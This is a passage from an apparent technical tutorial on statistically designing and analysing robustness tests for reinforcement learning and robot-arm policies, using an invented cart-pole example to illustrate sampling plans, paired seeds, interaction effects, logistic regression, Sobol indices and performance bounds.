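Plain random sampling would draw the five points independently, so three of them might land in light wind and none in strong wind. How much the Latin hypercube improves on this depends on the response. Drew and Homem-de-Mello (2005), in *Some Large Deviations Results for Latin Hypercube Sampling*, summarise the theory by splitting the response into parts:

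$$g(x) = \mu + g_1(x_1) + \cdots + g_d(x_d) + r(x).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average, each $g_j$ depends on a single factor, and $r$ is the remainder, including all interactions. In a large Latin hypercube sample, the single-factor parts add almost nothing to the variance of the estimated average, which leaves only the contribution of $r$. The gain over random sampling is therefore very large when the effects of the factors simply add up, and almost zero when the response consists mostly of interactions. A Latin hypercube can do slightly worse than random sampling, but its variance is never more than $n/(n-1)$ times as large, or about 2% higher for 50 points.

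McKay and colleagues proved that the variance of a Latin hypercube estimate is no higher than with random sampling if the response only rises or only falls as each factor increases. In their example, a burst water pipe with four uncertain inputs, they used each sampling method 50 times, with 16 runs each time. The standard deviation of the estimated average pressure was about a quarter as large with Latin hypercube sampling as with random sampling, so random sampling would need about 16 times as many runs to match it.

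That code always gives the same output for the same inputs, but a policy's episodes also vary with the starting state and the noise. This variation is part of $r$, so a Latin hypercube over wind and payload does not reduce it. With one episode per point and a yes-or-no response, this variation can account for most of the variance.

Latin hypercube sampling has a similar limit when the goal is to find rare failures. Suppose the sample has 50 points, as in Raz and colleagues' descent study. If the policy fails only in the strongest 2% of winds, a Latin hypercube always includes one such wind, while a random sample misses them all 36% of the time. If the policy fails only when wind and payload are both in their top 10%, a Latin hypercube has a 42% chance of including such a point, against 39% for a random sample.

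An unlucky shuffle can also put the points on a diagonal, with wind and payload rising together, which makes their effects hard to separate. With five points, one shuffle in 60 gives a perfect rising or falling order. With ten points this is very rare. In *Space-filling Design*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, a program needed about 4.5 million attempts to find a nearly perfect diagonal. Weaker patterns are more common. A simple remedy is to generate many Latin hypercubes and keep the one whose two closest points are farthest apart. According to the same chapter, a Latin hypercube may offer little advantage over random sampling when there are many factors and few points. *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (2025) also lists high-dimensional problems as an open challenge, as well as constrained problems, in which some combinations of factor levels are impossible.

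### Seeds and paired comparisons

A simulator draws its starting states and noise from a random number generator, and a seed sets where that generator begins. With the same seed, software and hardware, a frozen policy normally repeats the same episode exactly. Ten runs with one seed therefore count as one observation, and each independent replicate needs a new seed.

Fixed seeds are still useful for comparing conditions. In the cart-pole plan, the tester can run seeds 1 to 100 in all eight conditions. If seed 17 starts the pole in a difficult position, it does so in every condition, so the difficulty largely cancels out when the tester subtracts one result from another. For two conditions with equal variance $\sigma^2$ and $n$ seeds each, the variance of the difference between their averages is

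$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two responses to the same seed. At $\rho = 0.8$, 20 paired episodes per condition are as informative as 100 unpaired ones. Telford describes the same idea in industry, under the name of blocking: testers try both the old and the new procedure on material from each batch, so that differences between batches do not distort the comparison.

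Pairing can fail if one generator supplies both wind and sensor noise, because switching on the sensor noise uses up random numbers and changes the wind as well. Each source of randomness therefore needs its own generator. To compare two noise levels, the tester should also draw the same standard values in both conditions and multiply them by each condition's noise level.

The correlation $\rho$ can be low even when the code is correct. Young and Pugeault's simulated walker followed a completely different path about 50 steps after a tiny change, and $\rho$ may be close to zero for such a policy. Sharing seeds also means that the 800 cart-pole episodes would contain only 100 different starting states, so a tester who mainly wants the average over all conditions should use new seeds for each condition.

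### More conditions or more repeats

With a budget of 1,600 episodes, a tester could run 16 conditions 100 times each or 64 conditions 25 times each. The variance of an estimated main effect, $4\sigma^2/N$, depends only on the total number of episodes, so both plans estimate main effects equally well. At a success rate near 90%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points if the episodes are independent. The 64-condition plan also separates all 21 two-factor interactions. Telford therefore prefers new combinations to repeats, even when the simulation is random.

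Repeats matter more when the tester has to state a success rate for one condition, such as the worst weather in which the drone may fly. The standard error of that rate is 3 percentage points with 100 episodes and 6 with 25. A sensible compromise is to spread most of the episodes over many conditions and run a larger batch at the few that appear in a requirement.

On hardware, the order of the trials matters too. If a crew runs all the undisturbed trials first and the battery gradually weakens, the perturbations will appear more harmful than they are. A random order prevents this. Some factors, such as a bolted-on payload, take too long to change after every trial, and Telford points to split-plot designs for such cases. The crew then runs several trials with each payload before changing it, and the analysis has to account for this grouping.

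### One trained network or a training method

The 800 cart-pole episodes are the right evidence for an engineer who plans to install the tested network. But a researcher who wants to show that one training method produces more robust policies than another needs to repeat the experiment on independently trained networks.

Patterson and colleagues trained 30 agents with the same algorithm on a simple maze and found large differences in how well the agents performed. They compare evaluating an algorithm with animal research, where a scientist does not judge a subspecies of rat by one animal's run through a maze.

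Suppose that success rates vary between networks with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{net}}$, and that a single episode varies with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$. With $m$ networks and $n$ independent episodes each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{net}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{mn}.$$

If $\sigma_{\text{net}}$ is 10 percentage points and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ is 30, five networks with 1,000 episodes each give a standard error of 4.5 points. Twenty networks with 50 episodes each give 2.4 points with a fifth as many episodes. Running more episodes per network does not reduce the error due to differences between networks, so reporting 5,000 episodes as 5,000 repeats would greatly overstate the evidence about the method.

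The noise tests by You and colleagues covered 20 policies per method, so they support a comparison of methods, whereas Senczyszyn and colleagues tested a single drone policy. If a team trains ten networks and picks the one with the highest score, it should test that network on new seeds, because the score probably includes some luck.

### Screening first, then searching near the boundary

A tester rarely knows at the start which factors matter. Telford quotes a recommendation to spend only 25% of the resources on the first experiment, so that later runs can follow up on its results.

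The missile-defence study followed this approach with 47 factors. In one scenario, a resolution IV design with 512 runs measured the main effects but could not separate the 1,081 two-factor interactions. The team then needed 17 further designs, with 352 runs in total, to find the interactions that mattered. Telford concludes that the first screening should have been larger. In another scenario, the team ran a resolution V design with 4,096 runs from the start. The two-stage approach used 864 runs, about a fifth as many, but its error estimates were around three times as large. The team kept 11 of the 47 factors and tested them at three levels in 243 runs to measure curvature.

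Screening by main effects assumes that factors with important interactions also matter by themselves, which may not hold. For example, if a push is harmful only when it is toward the side carrying the payload, the direction of the push has no main effect. The tester should keep both factors in the plan when the physics suggests that they interact.

Once a few factors remain, the tester can search for the boundary where performance drops below an acceptable value. Each new test goes where a surrogate model, a cheap statistical approximation of the response, suggests it will be most useful. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which predicts the response at an untested point from nearby results and also gives an uncertainty $s(x)$ that grows with distance from the tested points. One way to measure how closely two points $x$ and $x'$ are related is

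$$k(x,x') = v\exp\left(-\sum_i \frac{(x_i-x'_i)^2}{\ell_i^2}\right),$$

where $v$ sets the overall variance. A short length $\ell_i$ means that the response changes quickly with factor $i$.

If the required success rate is $T$ and the model predicts $m(x)$, the tester can pick the point with the smallest value of

$$U(x) = \frac{|m(x)-T|}{s(x)}.$$

If the required rate is 90%, a point with a predicted rate of 91% and an uncertainty of 4 percentage points has $U = 0.25$. A point with a predicted rate of 60% and an uncertainty of 10 percentage points has $U = 3$. The tester runs the first point, because the second almost certainly fails the requirement. After running a batch of episodes there, the tester refits the model and repeats the search.

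The model assumes that neighbouring conditions give similar results, so it can miss a small region of failures far from any test. Lanus and colleagues caution that claims about untested conditions depend on other knowledge, such as physical laws and earlier experience. Because the search favours borderline conditions, the tester needs a separate random sample to estimate how often the policy will succeed in operation.

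### Adaptive testing on a real robot arm

Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, measured how many hardware trials adaptive selection saves. Their policy was π0, a pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. They fine-tuned it on 120 to 160 human demonstrations per task, without reinforcement learning. The robot arm had to pick up a block, set a cup upright, or take the lid off a pot and put a block inside.

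The study varied three factors: the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, the height of the table (three levels) and the position of the camera (three levels). Excluding combinations that the arm could not reach or in which objects would overlap left 2,331 valid configurations across the three tasks. The study tested all of them, at about a minute each, and scored how far the robot got through the task.

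They used the complete results to simulate two ways of choosing 100 trials for a task. Random selection picked configurations without using earlier results. Active selection started with 30 random configurations, fitted a surrogate model, and then repeatedly chose the configuration expected to be most informative. After each trial, they compared the model's predicted scores with the measured ones. Active selection typically reached random selection's lowest prediction error in 20 to 40 fewer trials.

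Random selection was still a strong baseline, and not every active variant beat it. The variant that Liao and colleagues judged best used four neural networks and chose configurations on which the networks' predictions disagreed. Random selection always used a Gaussian process, so part of that variant's advantage may come from the model rather than the choice of trials. All variants aimed to reduce uncertainty over the whole range of configurations, so the results do not show how well a search for the failure boundary would work.

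Performance was most sensitive to object position, slightly less to camera position and least to table height. Liao and colleagues note that this ranking depends on the size of each change, which was about 6 inches for the object, 2.5 feet for the camera and 1 inch for the table. When they changed several factors together, the total loss was roughly the sum of the losses from changing each factor alone. Testing one factor at a time would therefore have been enough to predict the combined losses fairly well on these tasks, but confirming those predictions required testing the factors together.

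## Estimating effects and interactions from the test results

### Choosing the response

Before calculating any effects, the tester has to decide which measure of performance to analyse. Mean return is the usual choice, but it can hide how much the episodes differ, as in the example of the two imagined kitchen robots.

Flageat and colleagues therefore measure the spread of returns as well. They ran each policy 256 times and calculated the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between an episode's return and the median return. They offer the interquartile range, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as an alternative. Outliers have little effect on either measure, which is a drawback if the outliers are the failures. If the robot that burns the eggs on 15% of mornings cooks equally good breakfasts on all the others, both measures are zero and the robot looks consistent. The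 failure rate and the 10th percentile would both show the failures, since the 10th percentile falls among the burnt breakfasts.

To compare policies, Flageat and colleagues subtract a multiple of the spread from the mean:

$$\mathrm{LCB} = \text{mean return} - \alpha \times \text{spread}.$$

The user picks $\alpha$ according to how much consistency matters. On a simulated four-legged robot with random starting states, SAC had a mean return of 7,269, against 5,306 for an evolution strategy, which trains by randomly varying a policy's weights. With $\alpha = 2{,}000$, the order reversed, with combined scores of 3,646 for SAC and 4,627 for the evolution strategy. The median absolute deviations were only 1.70 and 0.31, respectively, so the order reverses only if the user would give up at least about 1,400 points of return to reduce the spread by one point. The mean and the spread should be reported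 alongside a combined score like this.

Rare failures are also easy to miss. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of training runs of DQN, a standard learning algorithm, went very badly on one task. At that rate, ten runs have about a 60% chance of including no such failure. The same arithmetic applies to ten episodes of a frozen policy that fails 5% of the time. Patterson and colleagues also caution against dropping the best and worst quarters of the results before averaging, because this can remove the failures that matter. Time limits can have a similar effect. When the researchers shortened the maximum episode length on a task where slow episodes score badly, the results looked better and less variable.

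Success rate is less informative near 0% or 100%, where it barely changes. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared six robot systems whose success rates differed by only 1.58 percentage points on undisturbed tasks. Under perturbations, their average success rates differed by 14.62 points. GR00T-N1.7 scored higher than π0.5 without perturbations (97.9% against 96.5%) but lower with them (75.1% against 85.3%). When success rates are low, partial credit helps. In *RoboLab*, a simulated benchmark for robot arms (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 completed only 13.5% of complex tasks but earned 0.44 out of 1 on a score that counts finished subtasks.

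For the cart-pole, sensible summary measures are the success rate, the median peak lean and the 95th percentile of peak lean. With 100 episodes per condition, the 95th percentile depends on about five episodes, so it is only a rough estimate.

### Effects in the eight-condition plan

The test planned in the previous section runs a cart-pole policy under eight conditions, with action noise (A), observation noise (B) and a longer pole (C) each switched on or off. Suppose the tester runs 100 independent episodes in each condition and gets the invented success rates below. Each label lists the factors that are switched on, and (1) is the nominal condition.

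| Condition | Success, normal pole | Condition | Success, longer pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) | 98% | c | 95% |
| a | 94% | ac | 90% |
| b | 92% | bc | 88% |
| ab | 70% | abc | 57% |

The main effect of action noise is then

$$A = \frac{94+70+90+57}{4} - \frac{98+92+95+88}{4} = 77.75 - 93.25 = -15.5.$$

The same calculation gives −17.5 points for observation noise and −6 for the longer pole.

To find the interaction between action noise and observation noise, the tester calculates the effect of action noise with and without observation noise. Without observation noise, action noise lowers success by 4 points with the normal pole and 5 with the longer one, or 4.5 on average. With observation noise, the losses are 22 and 31 points, or 26.5 on average. By convention, the interaction AB is half the difference between these two effects, which is $(-26.5+4.5)/2 = -11$ points. The main effect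 of action noise is their average, −15.5 points, so reporting it alone would overstate the loss without observation noise and understate the loss with it.

The tester also needs to know how much of this could be luck. If condition $i$ has success rate $p_i$ over 100 episodes, its variance is $p_i(1-p_i)/100$. Every effect adds or subtracts all eight rates and divides by four, so they all have the same standard error:

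$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{100}} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}.$$

| Effect | Estimate (points) | Estimate divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A, action noise | −15.5 | −6.7 |
| B, observation noise | −17.5 | −7.6 |
| C, longer pole | −6 | −2.6 |
| AB | −11 | −4.8 |
| AC | −2.5 | −1.1 |
| BC | −2.5 | −1.1 |
| ABC | −2 | −0.9 |

The data clearly support A, B and AB. The last three estimates are about as large as chance alone would produce, although they could also include real effects of a few points.

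Some studies add perturbations one after another instead of testing every combination. *OmniPiano*, for example, progressively combines perturbations of observations, rewards, actions, gravity and hand pose on a piece for three simulated hands. This measures the effect of each perturbation only when the earlier ones are already present. In the cart-pole data, action noise lowers the score by 4 points if it is added first and by 31 points if it is added last. A tester who wants to rank perturbations from such a sequence should repeat it in several orders.

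### How the scale changes the interaction

Action noise alone lowers the success rate by 4 points, and observation noise alone lowers it by 6. If the losses added up, condition ab would succeed $98-4-6 = 88$% of the time. The observed rate is 70%, which is 18 points lower than this sum predicts.

Success rates cannot rise above 100%, however, so equal steps in percentage points may not mean equal steps in difficulty. Analysts often use odds instead, which are successes divided by failures. The nominal odds are $98/2 = 49$. Action noise reduces them to 15.7, dividing them by about 3.1, and observation noise reduces them to 11.5, dividing them by about 4.3. If the two acted independently on this scale, both divisions would apply:

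$$\frac{49}{3.13 \times 4.26} \approx 3.7, \qquad p = \frac{3.7}{1+3.7} \approx 79\%.$$

Changing the scale removed half of the gap. The rest is much less certain than it looks, because the nominal odds depend on only two failures in 100 episodes. With one failure instead of two, the prediction would have been 65%, below the observed 70%, and the interaction on the odds scale would have changed sign. With three failures, the prediction would have been 85%.

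Both scales are valid. The policy fails in 30% of episodes in the combined condition whichever scale is used, and someone deciding whether to deploy it needs that percentage. The odds are more useful for judging whether the two kinds of noise amplify each other or only use up the same safety margin. If the pole falls whenever the total disturbance exceeds some limit, two errors that each cause few failures alone can cause many together, even though their contributions to the disturbance only add. Peak lean can help distinguish these cases as long as the pole stays up in most episodes.

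### What half the plan would have shown

To save time, the tester might have run only conditions a, b, c and abc. The estimated effect of the longer pole would then be

$$\frac{95+57}{2} - \frac{94+92}{2} = 76-93 = -17 \text{ points},$$

almost three times the −6 from the full plan. C and AB are aliases in these four conditions, so the estimate is their sum, $-6-11 = -17$. An engineer who acted on it might spend weeks on pole length when most of the damage comes from the two kinds of noise acting together.

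In the other half, (1), ab, ac and bc, the estimate is C minus AB. It would be +5 points, which would wrongly suggest that a longer pole helps. Averaging −17 and +5 gives the correct effect, −6, and subtracting +5 from −17 and halving the result gives the interaction, −11. A tester who finds an implausible effect in a half fraction can therefore run the missing half to separate the main effect from the interaction, provided nothing else has changed in the meantime.

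### Analysis of variance

Analysis of variance splits the total variation in the results into a part for each effect and a remainder for random variation within conditions. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the sum of squares for one effect in a balanced two-level plan with $N$ episodes is $N \times \text{effect}^2/4$. For action noise, that is $800 \times 0.155^2/4 = 4.8$.

The variation within conditions totals 84.8. Dividing it by 792, the number of episodes minus the number of conditions, gives 0.107 as the typical contribution of chance. An effect's $F$ is its sum of squares divided by this value. Here, if the effect were absent, $F$ would exceed about 3.9 by chance less than 5% of the time.

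| Effect | Sum of squares | Share of variation between conditions | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.81 | 33.4% | 44.9 |
| B | 6.13 | 42.5% | 57.2 |
| C | 0.72 | 5.0% | 6.7 |
| AB | 2.42 | 16.8% | 22.6 |
| AC | 0.13 | 0.9% | 1.2 |
| BC | 0.13 | 0.9% | 1.2 |
| ABC | 0.08 | 0.6% | 0.7 |

The method assumes that episodes are independent and that their variance is the same in every condition. Success data don't meet the second assumption, since the variance of a single episode is 0.02 in the nominal condition and 0.25 in abc. In a balanced plan this matters little for the overall effects, but it distorts comparisons between individual conditions. For example, going from ab to abc lowers success by 13 points. The standard error of this difference is 4.6 points with the pooled variance, which makes the loss look firm, but 6.7 points with the two conditions' own variances, which makes it look uncertain.

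Testing many effects makes false alarms more likely. If none of the perturbations had any effect, seven independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one false alarm about 30% of the time. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.7% here. The longer pole's effect, at 2.6 standard errors, narrowly misses this threshold because a result that extreme would occur by chance about 0.9% of the time. This is a reason to run more episodes with the longer pole rather than to conclude that length is harmless. Larger benchmarks can produce many more false alarms. *RobustRLlib* covers 273 perturbation configurations, and testing each at the 5% level would produce about 14 significant results even if none had any effect.

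Independence fails when results share a source of variation, such as common seeds across conditions. A mixed-effects model handles this by estimating a separate adjustment for each group. *InterPReT* (2026) used one to analyse driving policies that members of the public had trained. The tests included 47 starting configurations on each of ten new tracks, 46 difficult starts on the training track, and two levels of action noise. Its model was

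$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{algorithm} + \beta_2\,\text{condition} + \beta_3\,(\text{algorithm} \times \text{condition}) + u_p + v_t + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is the response, $u_p$ adjusts for the participant, $v_t$ adjusts for the track and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The term $\beta_3$ measures whether one algorithm loses more than the other when conditions change. Without $u_p$, hundreds of results from one participant's policy would count as independent evidence about the algorithm. In a cart-pole plan with common seeds, the seed would take the place of the track.

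### Logistic regression for success and failure

Logistic regression avoids the assumption of equal variance. It models the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_A A + \beta_B B + \beta_C C + \beta_{AB}AB + \ldots$$

Here $A$ is 1 if action noise is present and 0 otherwise, and the other factors are coded the same way. In the cart-pole data, $\beta_A = \ln(15.7/49) = -1.14$ with the other two factors off. The model always predicts a success rate between 0% and 100%, and its factors can be continuous noise levels as well as on-off switches. It also works for Latin hypercube samples with only one episode per point.

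The logistic model assumes that the log-odds change linearly with each factor unless the tester adds further terms. It would not fit well if the policy tolerates all noise up to a limit and then fails abruptly, and it would not fit at all if the policy does worst at a medium push. Plotting the observed success rate against each factor, in a few broad bands, is a quick way to check for such patterns.

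Whether the AB interaction is clearly different from zero depends on the scale. In percentage points, it is nearly five standard errors from zero. In log-odds, averaged over the two pole lengths, it is −0.71 with a standard error of 0.58, which is compatible with zero. Reporting only that "the interaction was not significant" would be correct for the logistic model but would leave out that success fell to 70% and 57% in the combined conditions, so the fitted success rates belong next to the coefficients.

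Ceiling effects cause a more serious problem. If the policy succeeded in all 100 episodes under the nominal condition, the observed odds of success would be infinite and the fit would push $\beta_0$ up without limit. Standard software may then report an enormous coefficient with an even larger standard error. Penalised logistic regression keeps the coefficients finite, but it doesn't add information about how rarely the policy fails. Running more episodes or choosing a harsher low level can provide that information.

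### Sobol indices for space-filling samples

In a Latin hypercube sample, every factor takes many values, so there are no two groups to compare. Variance-based sensitivity analysis asks instead how much of the variance in the response comes from each factor. For a response $Y$ and factors $X_1, \ldots, X_d$, the first-order Sobol index and the total index of factor $i$ are

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_{Ti} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{\sim i}]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

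where $X_{\sim i}$ means all factors except $i$. The first index covers what the factor does by itself. The second also includes every interaction it takes part in.

In the cart-pole table, the percentages in the third column are the Sobol indices if each factor is equally likely to be off or on and $Y$ is the success rate of a condition. Action noise (A) has a first-order, or main, index of 33%. Adding the three interactions that involve A gives its total index of 52%. The total index is 61% for observation noise and 7% for pole length. The totals add up to 120% because each interaction counts towards every factor in it. *A Framework for Approximating Perturbed Optimal Control Problems* (2024) points out this overlap and suggests that main indices would be a better basis for dropping parameters if one could compute them exactly. That seems risky for sensitivity testing, because a factor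 that matters only in combination with another can have a main index of zero. Leaving out a factor is safer when its total index is near zero.

The calculation needs many runs. The scheme in *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) takes $N(2D+2)$ runs for $D$ inputs and a base sample of $N$, which is 16,000 runs for seven inputs and $N = 1{,}000$. The scheme also requires sets of runs in which some inputs change while others stay exactly the same, and an ordinary Latin hypercube sample does not provide these.

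A surrogate model solves both problems. *Co-Design of Rover Wheels and Control using Bayesian Optimization and Rover-Terrain Simulations* (2026) simulated 2,000 wheel designs, fitted a surrogate to the results, and calculated the indices from 40,000 evaluations of the surrogate, which take little computation. The outer radius of the wheel mattered most. A plot of predicted performance against radius showed that the best radius lay between about 9 and 12 centimetres and that a bigger wheel was not necessarily better, which could not be learned from the indices. A tester who does the same with a policy should first check the surrogate against test conditions left out of the fit, because any errors in the surrogate will affect the indices.

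Random variation between episodes also lowers the indices. In the cart-pole data, differences between conditions account for only 14.5% of the variance in single-episode outcomes. If the tester used individual successes and failures as $Y$, the first-order index of action noise would fall from 33% to about 5%. It would fall because the outcome of one episode is mostly random, even though the effect of action noise on the success probability would be unchanged. To avoid this, the tester can average many episodes at each point or fit a surrogate to the success probability.

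The indices also depend on the ranges chosen for the factors. If the response is linear, doubling a factor's range quadruples the variance it contributes, so a factor can rank as most important because the tester gave it a wide range. The usual definition assumes that factors vary independently, but wind speed and turbulence do not in real weather.

Derivative-based measures are a cheaper option. They average the squared slope of the response with respect to each factor, and under certain conditions this gives an upper bound on the total Sobol index. For a factor scaled to run uniformly from 0 to 1,

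$$S_{Ti} \le \frac{1}{\pi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_i}\right)^{2}\right].$$

A very small bound is therefore enough to rule a factor out. The bound is useless for a yes-or-no response, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. It can also be too large to be useful for the walking policies with positive Lyapunov exponents, because the effect of a tiny change in a parameter can grow exponentially over the episode.

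The result also depends on whether the policy was running. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) calculated derivative-based measures for an uncontrolled cart-pole falling from near the upright position. These measures rank parameters by their effect on the uncontrolled machine, but a policy may compensate for the most influential one and struggle with another. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) kept two trained neural-network controllers in the loop, as a sensitivity test of a policy requires, but it used fixed starting conditions, and other starts might give a different ranking. Squaring the slope also discards its sign. In the same study, a real pendulum recovered better from taps in one direction than in the other, and no index based on squared slopes would show this difference.

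### Inferring conditions from successes

The methods so far predict the outcome from the conditions. Yang and colleagues reverse the question in RoboLab and ask which conditions were likely, given that the policy succeeded. This approach, simulation-based inference, starts from Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta \mid x) \propto p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the conditions, such as how far a camera has moved, and $x$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The prior $p(\theta)$ says how common each condition is before anyone sees the outcome. Yang and colleagues proceed in four steps:

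1. Run episodes under varied conditions and record each pair of $\theta$ and $x$.
2. Train a neural network to estimate the distribution of $\theta$ for a given outcome. It can handle continuous factors, such as distance, together with categories, such as table material.
3. Draw 5,000 values of $\theta$ from the network's distribution for successful episodes.
4. Reweight these values to undo any unevenness in how often the test used each condition, as if every value had been equally common.

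A policy needs the camera to stay in place if its successes cluster near zero displacement, and tolerates movement if they spread over the whole range. The policies were pretrained robot models fine-tuned on recordings of a real arm, so they are not examples of reinforcement learning. Across the models, successes clustered tightly around small displacements of the wrist camera, and much less tightly for the external camera. On two simple tasks, π0.5 also succeeded less often with a displaced wrist camera (60% of episodes) than with a displaced external camera (85%). For its predecessor π0, the figures were 10% and 50%.

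With a uniform prior, the distribution given success is the success-rate curve rescaled so that its area is 1. This rescaling removes the overall level of success, so a policy whose success rate falls from 90% to 45% as the camera moves has the same distribution as one whose rate falls from 20% to 10%. Anyone who uses this method should therefore report the success rates too.

The amount of data is another concern. Yang and colleagues randomised the camera poses in batches of 10 episodes, and they warn that a success rate near 50% from 10 episodes is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. They recommend at least 100 episodes for conclusions about one task. Reweighting can increase the uncertainty near zero distance, because random shifts in three dimensions rarely produce a very small distance and the few episodes there may receive large weights. The distance also adds metres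 and radians at equal weight, so a 10-centimetre shift counts the same as a rotation of about 6 degrees.

For one or two continuous factors, logistic regression would provide much the same information with fewer assumptions to check. Simulation-based inference is more attractive when there are many factors of mixed types or when successes occur in several separate regions, but it needs more episodes in those cases.

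### Matched tests of combined perturbations

An interaction calculated from success rates can be zero even when combining perturbations changes many individual outcomes. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, designed the LIBERO-CTRL benchmark to detect this. They tested six vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. These policies learn mostly from human demonstrations, so the results show what can happen when perturbations combine but do not measure how often it happens to policies trained by reinforcement learning.

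The benchmark has six types of perturbation: camera position, lighting, the robot's starting pose, image noise and blur, errors in carrying out actions, and rewording of the instruction. There are three levels of severity, and for all types except rewording, the middle and severe perturbations are two and four times as large as the mild one, measured in scaled units. For actions, the three levels are about 10, 20 and 40 millimetres of error in the arm's position.

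Sawada and Kasahara took 10 starting states from each of 40 simulated tasks and assigned each state a fixed set of perturbation values, giving 400 matched configurations. At every severity, each policy attempted every configuration seven times, once with each of the six perturbations alone and once with all six together. Including 2,000 undisturbed episodes per policy, the main comparison has 62,400 episodes.

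Matching matters because success rates do not show which configurations fail. Suppose a policy succeeds in 75% of configurations under each of two perturbations. The share that passes both tests is 75% if both perturbations cause failures in the same quarter of the configurations, 50% if they cause failures in non-overlapping quarters, and about 56% if the failures are independent.

The analysis uses three success rates. $S_{\text{indep}}$ is the product of the six single-perturbation rates, the prediction if failures are unrelated. $S_{\text{conj}}$ is the observed share of configurations that pass all six tests separately. $S_{\text{sim}}$ is the success rate with all six perturbations at once. The difference between the last and the first splits exactly into two parts:

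$$S_{\text{sim}} - S_{\text{indep}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{conj}} - S_{\text{indep}})}_{D} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{sim}} - S_{\text{conj}})}_{I}.$$

$D$ measures how far the separate failures overlap, and the tester can calculate it without ever combining perturbations. $I$ needs the combined test. It is the difference between two rates of change:

$$I = R_c - R_e.$$

$R_e$ is the rate of emergent failures, in which a configuration passes all six separate tests but fails the combined one. $R_c$ is the rate of compensated successes, in which a configuration fails at least one separate test but passes the combined one. $I$ can be close to zero even when both rates are large.

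| Policy and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Total changed | $I$ in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, middle | 13.5% | 13.75% | 27.25% | +0.25 (−6.0 to +6.5) |
| UniVLA, mild | 16.5% | 12.5% | 29.0% | −4.0 (−10.0 to +2.25) |
| π0.5, middle | 20.25% | 13.25% | 33.5% | −7.0 (−13.5 to −0.5) |
| VLA-JEPA, middle | 22.75% | 11.75% | 34.5% | −11.0 (−19.5 to −2.75) |

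For OpenVLA-OFT, the two kinds of change cancel almost exactly, yet more than a quarter of the configurations changed outcome. VLA-JEPA's 34.5% was the largest total among the 18 combinations of policy and severity. The intervals come from resampling whole tasks, because the ten configurations within a task are not independent. The interval for $I$ excludes zero in 10 of the 18 combinations.

For VLA-JEPA at mild severity, the separate tests identified riskier configurations but missed most of the failures in the combined test. The published rates imply that about 11% of the configurations that passed every separate test failed the combined test, compared with about 27% of the others. Configurations that passed every separate test accounted for 75% of the combined-test failures, but they made up about 88% of all configurations, so most failures would fall among them even if the separate tests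 predicted nothing.

Some of the changes may also be luck. A policy that acts with some randomness and succeeds 95% of the time in every configuration, whatever the perturbation, would pass all six separate tests in only $0.95^6 = 73.5$% of configurations. By chance alone, 25% of configurations would then count as compensated successes and nearly 4% as emergent failures. Sawada and Kasahara repeated all perturbed tests for the three policies that choose actions with some randomness, and neither rate moved by more than 2.75 points. This doesn't rule out luck, because the hypothetical policy's rates would also stay the same when different configurations failed. Measuring how often the outcome changes when the same configuration runs twice under the same condition would settle the matter.

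Random action choice cannot fully explain the changed outcomes, because OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA were not among those three policies and 27% and 29% of their outcomes still changed. The imaginary policy also has far more compensated successes than emergent failures, whereas in the table the two are nearly equal or emergent failures are more common. Small differences might still grow during an episode, as they did for the simulated walkers, and change borderline outcomes in either direction. The repeats also weakened one result in the table, shrinking $I$ for π0.5 at the middle level from −7 to −3 points, while the two underlying rates changed much less.

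Floor effects also limit the comparison. The smallest policy, PredVLA, did so badly with reworded instructions that it succeeded in at most 1.2% of combined tests. Its outcomes changed in no more than 1.25% of configurations because it had almost no successes that could become failures.

To apply the same analysis to a reinforcement learning policy, a tester can use the same seeds in every condition and add a condition that combines all the perturbations to the single-perturbation tests. Rerunning each condition with different action noise would give the missing baseline for chance. If the combined condition produces many emergent failures, it won't show which perturbations caused them, because all were present at once. With six factors, finding the responsible pairs takes a full factorial plan of 64 conditions, or a fraction of it that can estimate each two-factor interaction separately.

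## Turning test results into stated performance bounds

Main effects and interactions show an engineer which errors matter. To decide whether to install the policy, the engineer also needs a lower bound on its performance and a measure of how strongly the data support that bound.

### What a bound has to specify

A usable bound names the policy version, the perturbations and their ranges, the response, the required value, the confidence level, and whether the evidence comes from a simulator or from hardware. For a cart-pole policy, it might read:

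> Policy 3.2 keeps the pole up for all 500 steps in at least 94.2% of episodes, with 95% confidence. The angle reading has a constant offset, drawn uniformly between −2 and +2 degrees for each episode, plus fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees at every step. All other conditions are nominal. The policy succeeded in all 50 independent test episodes in simulator build 41. The requirement was 90%.

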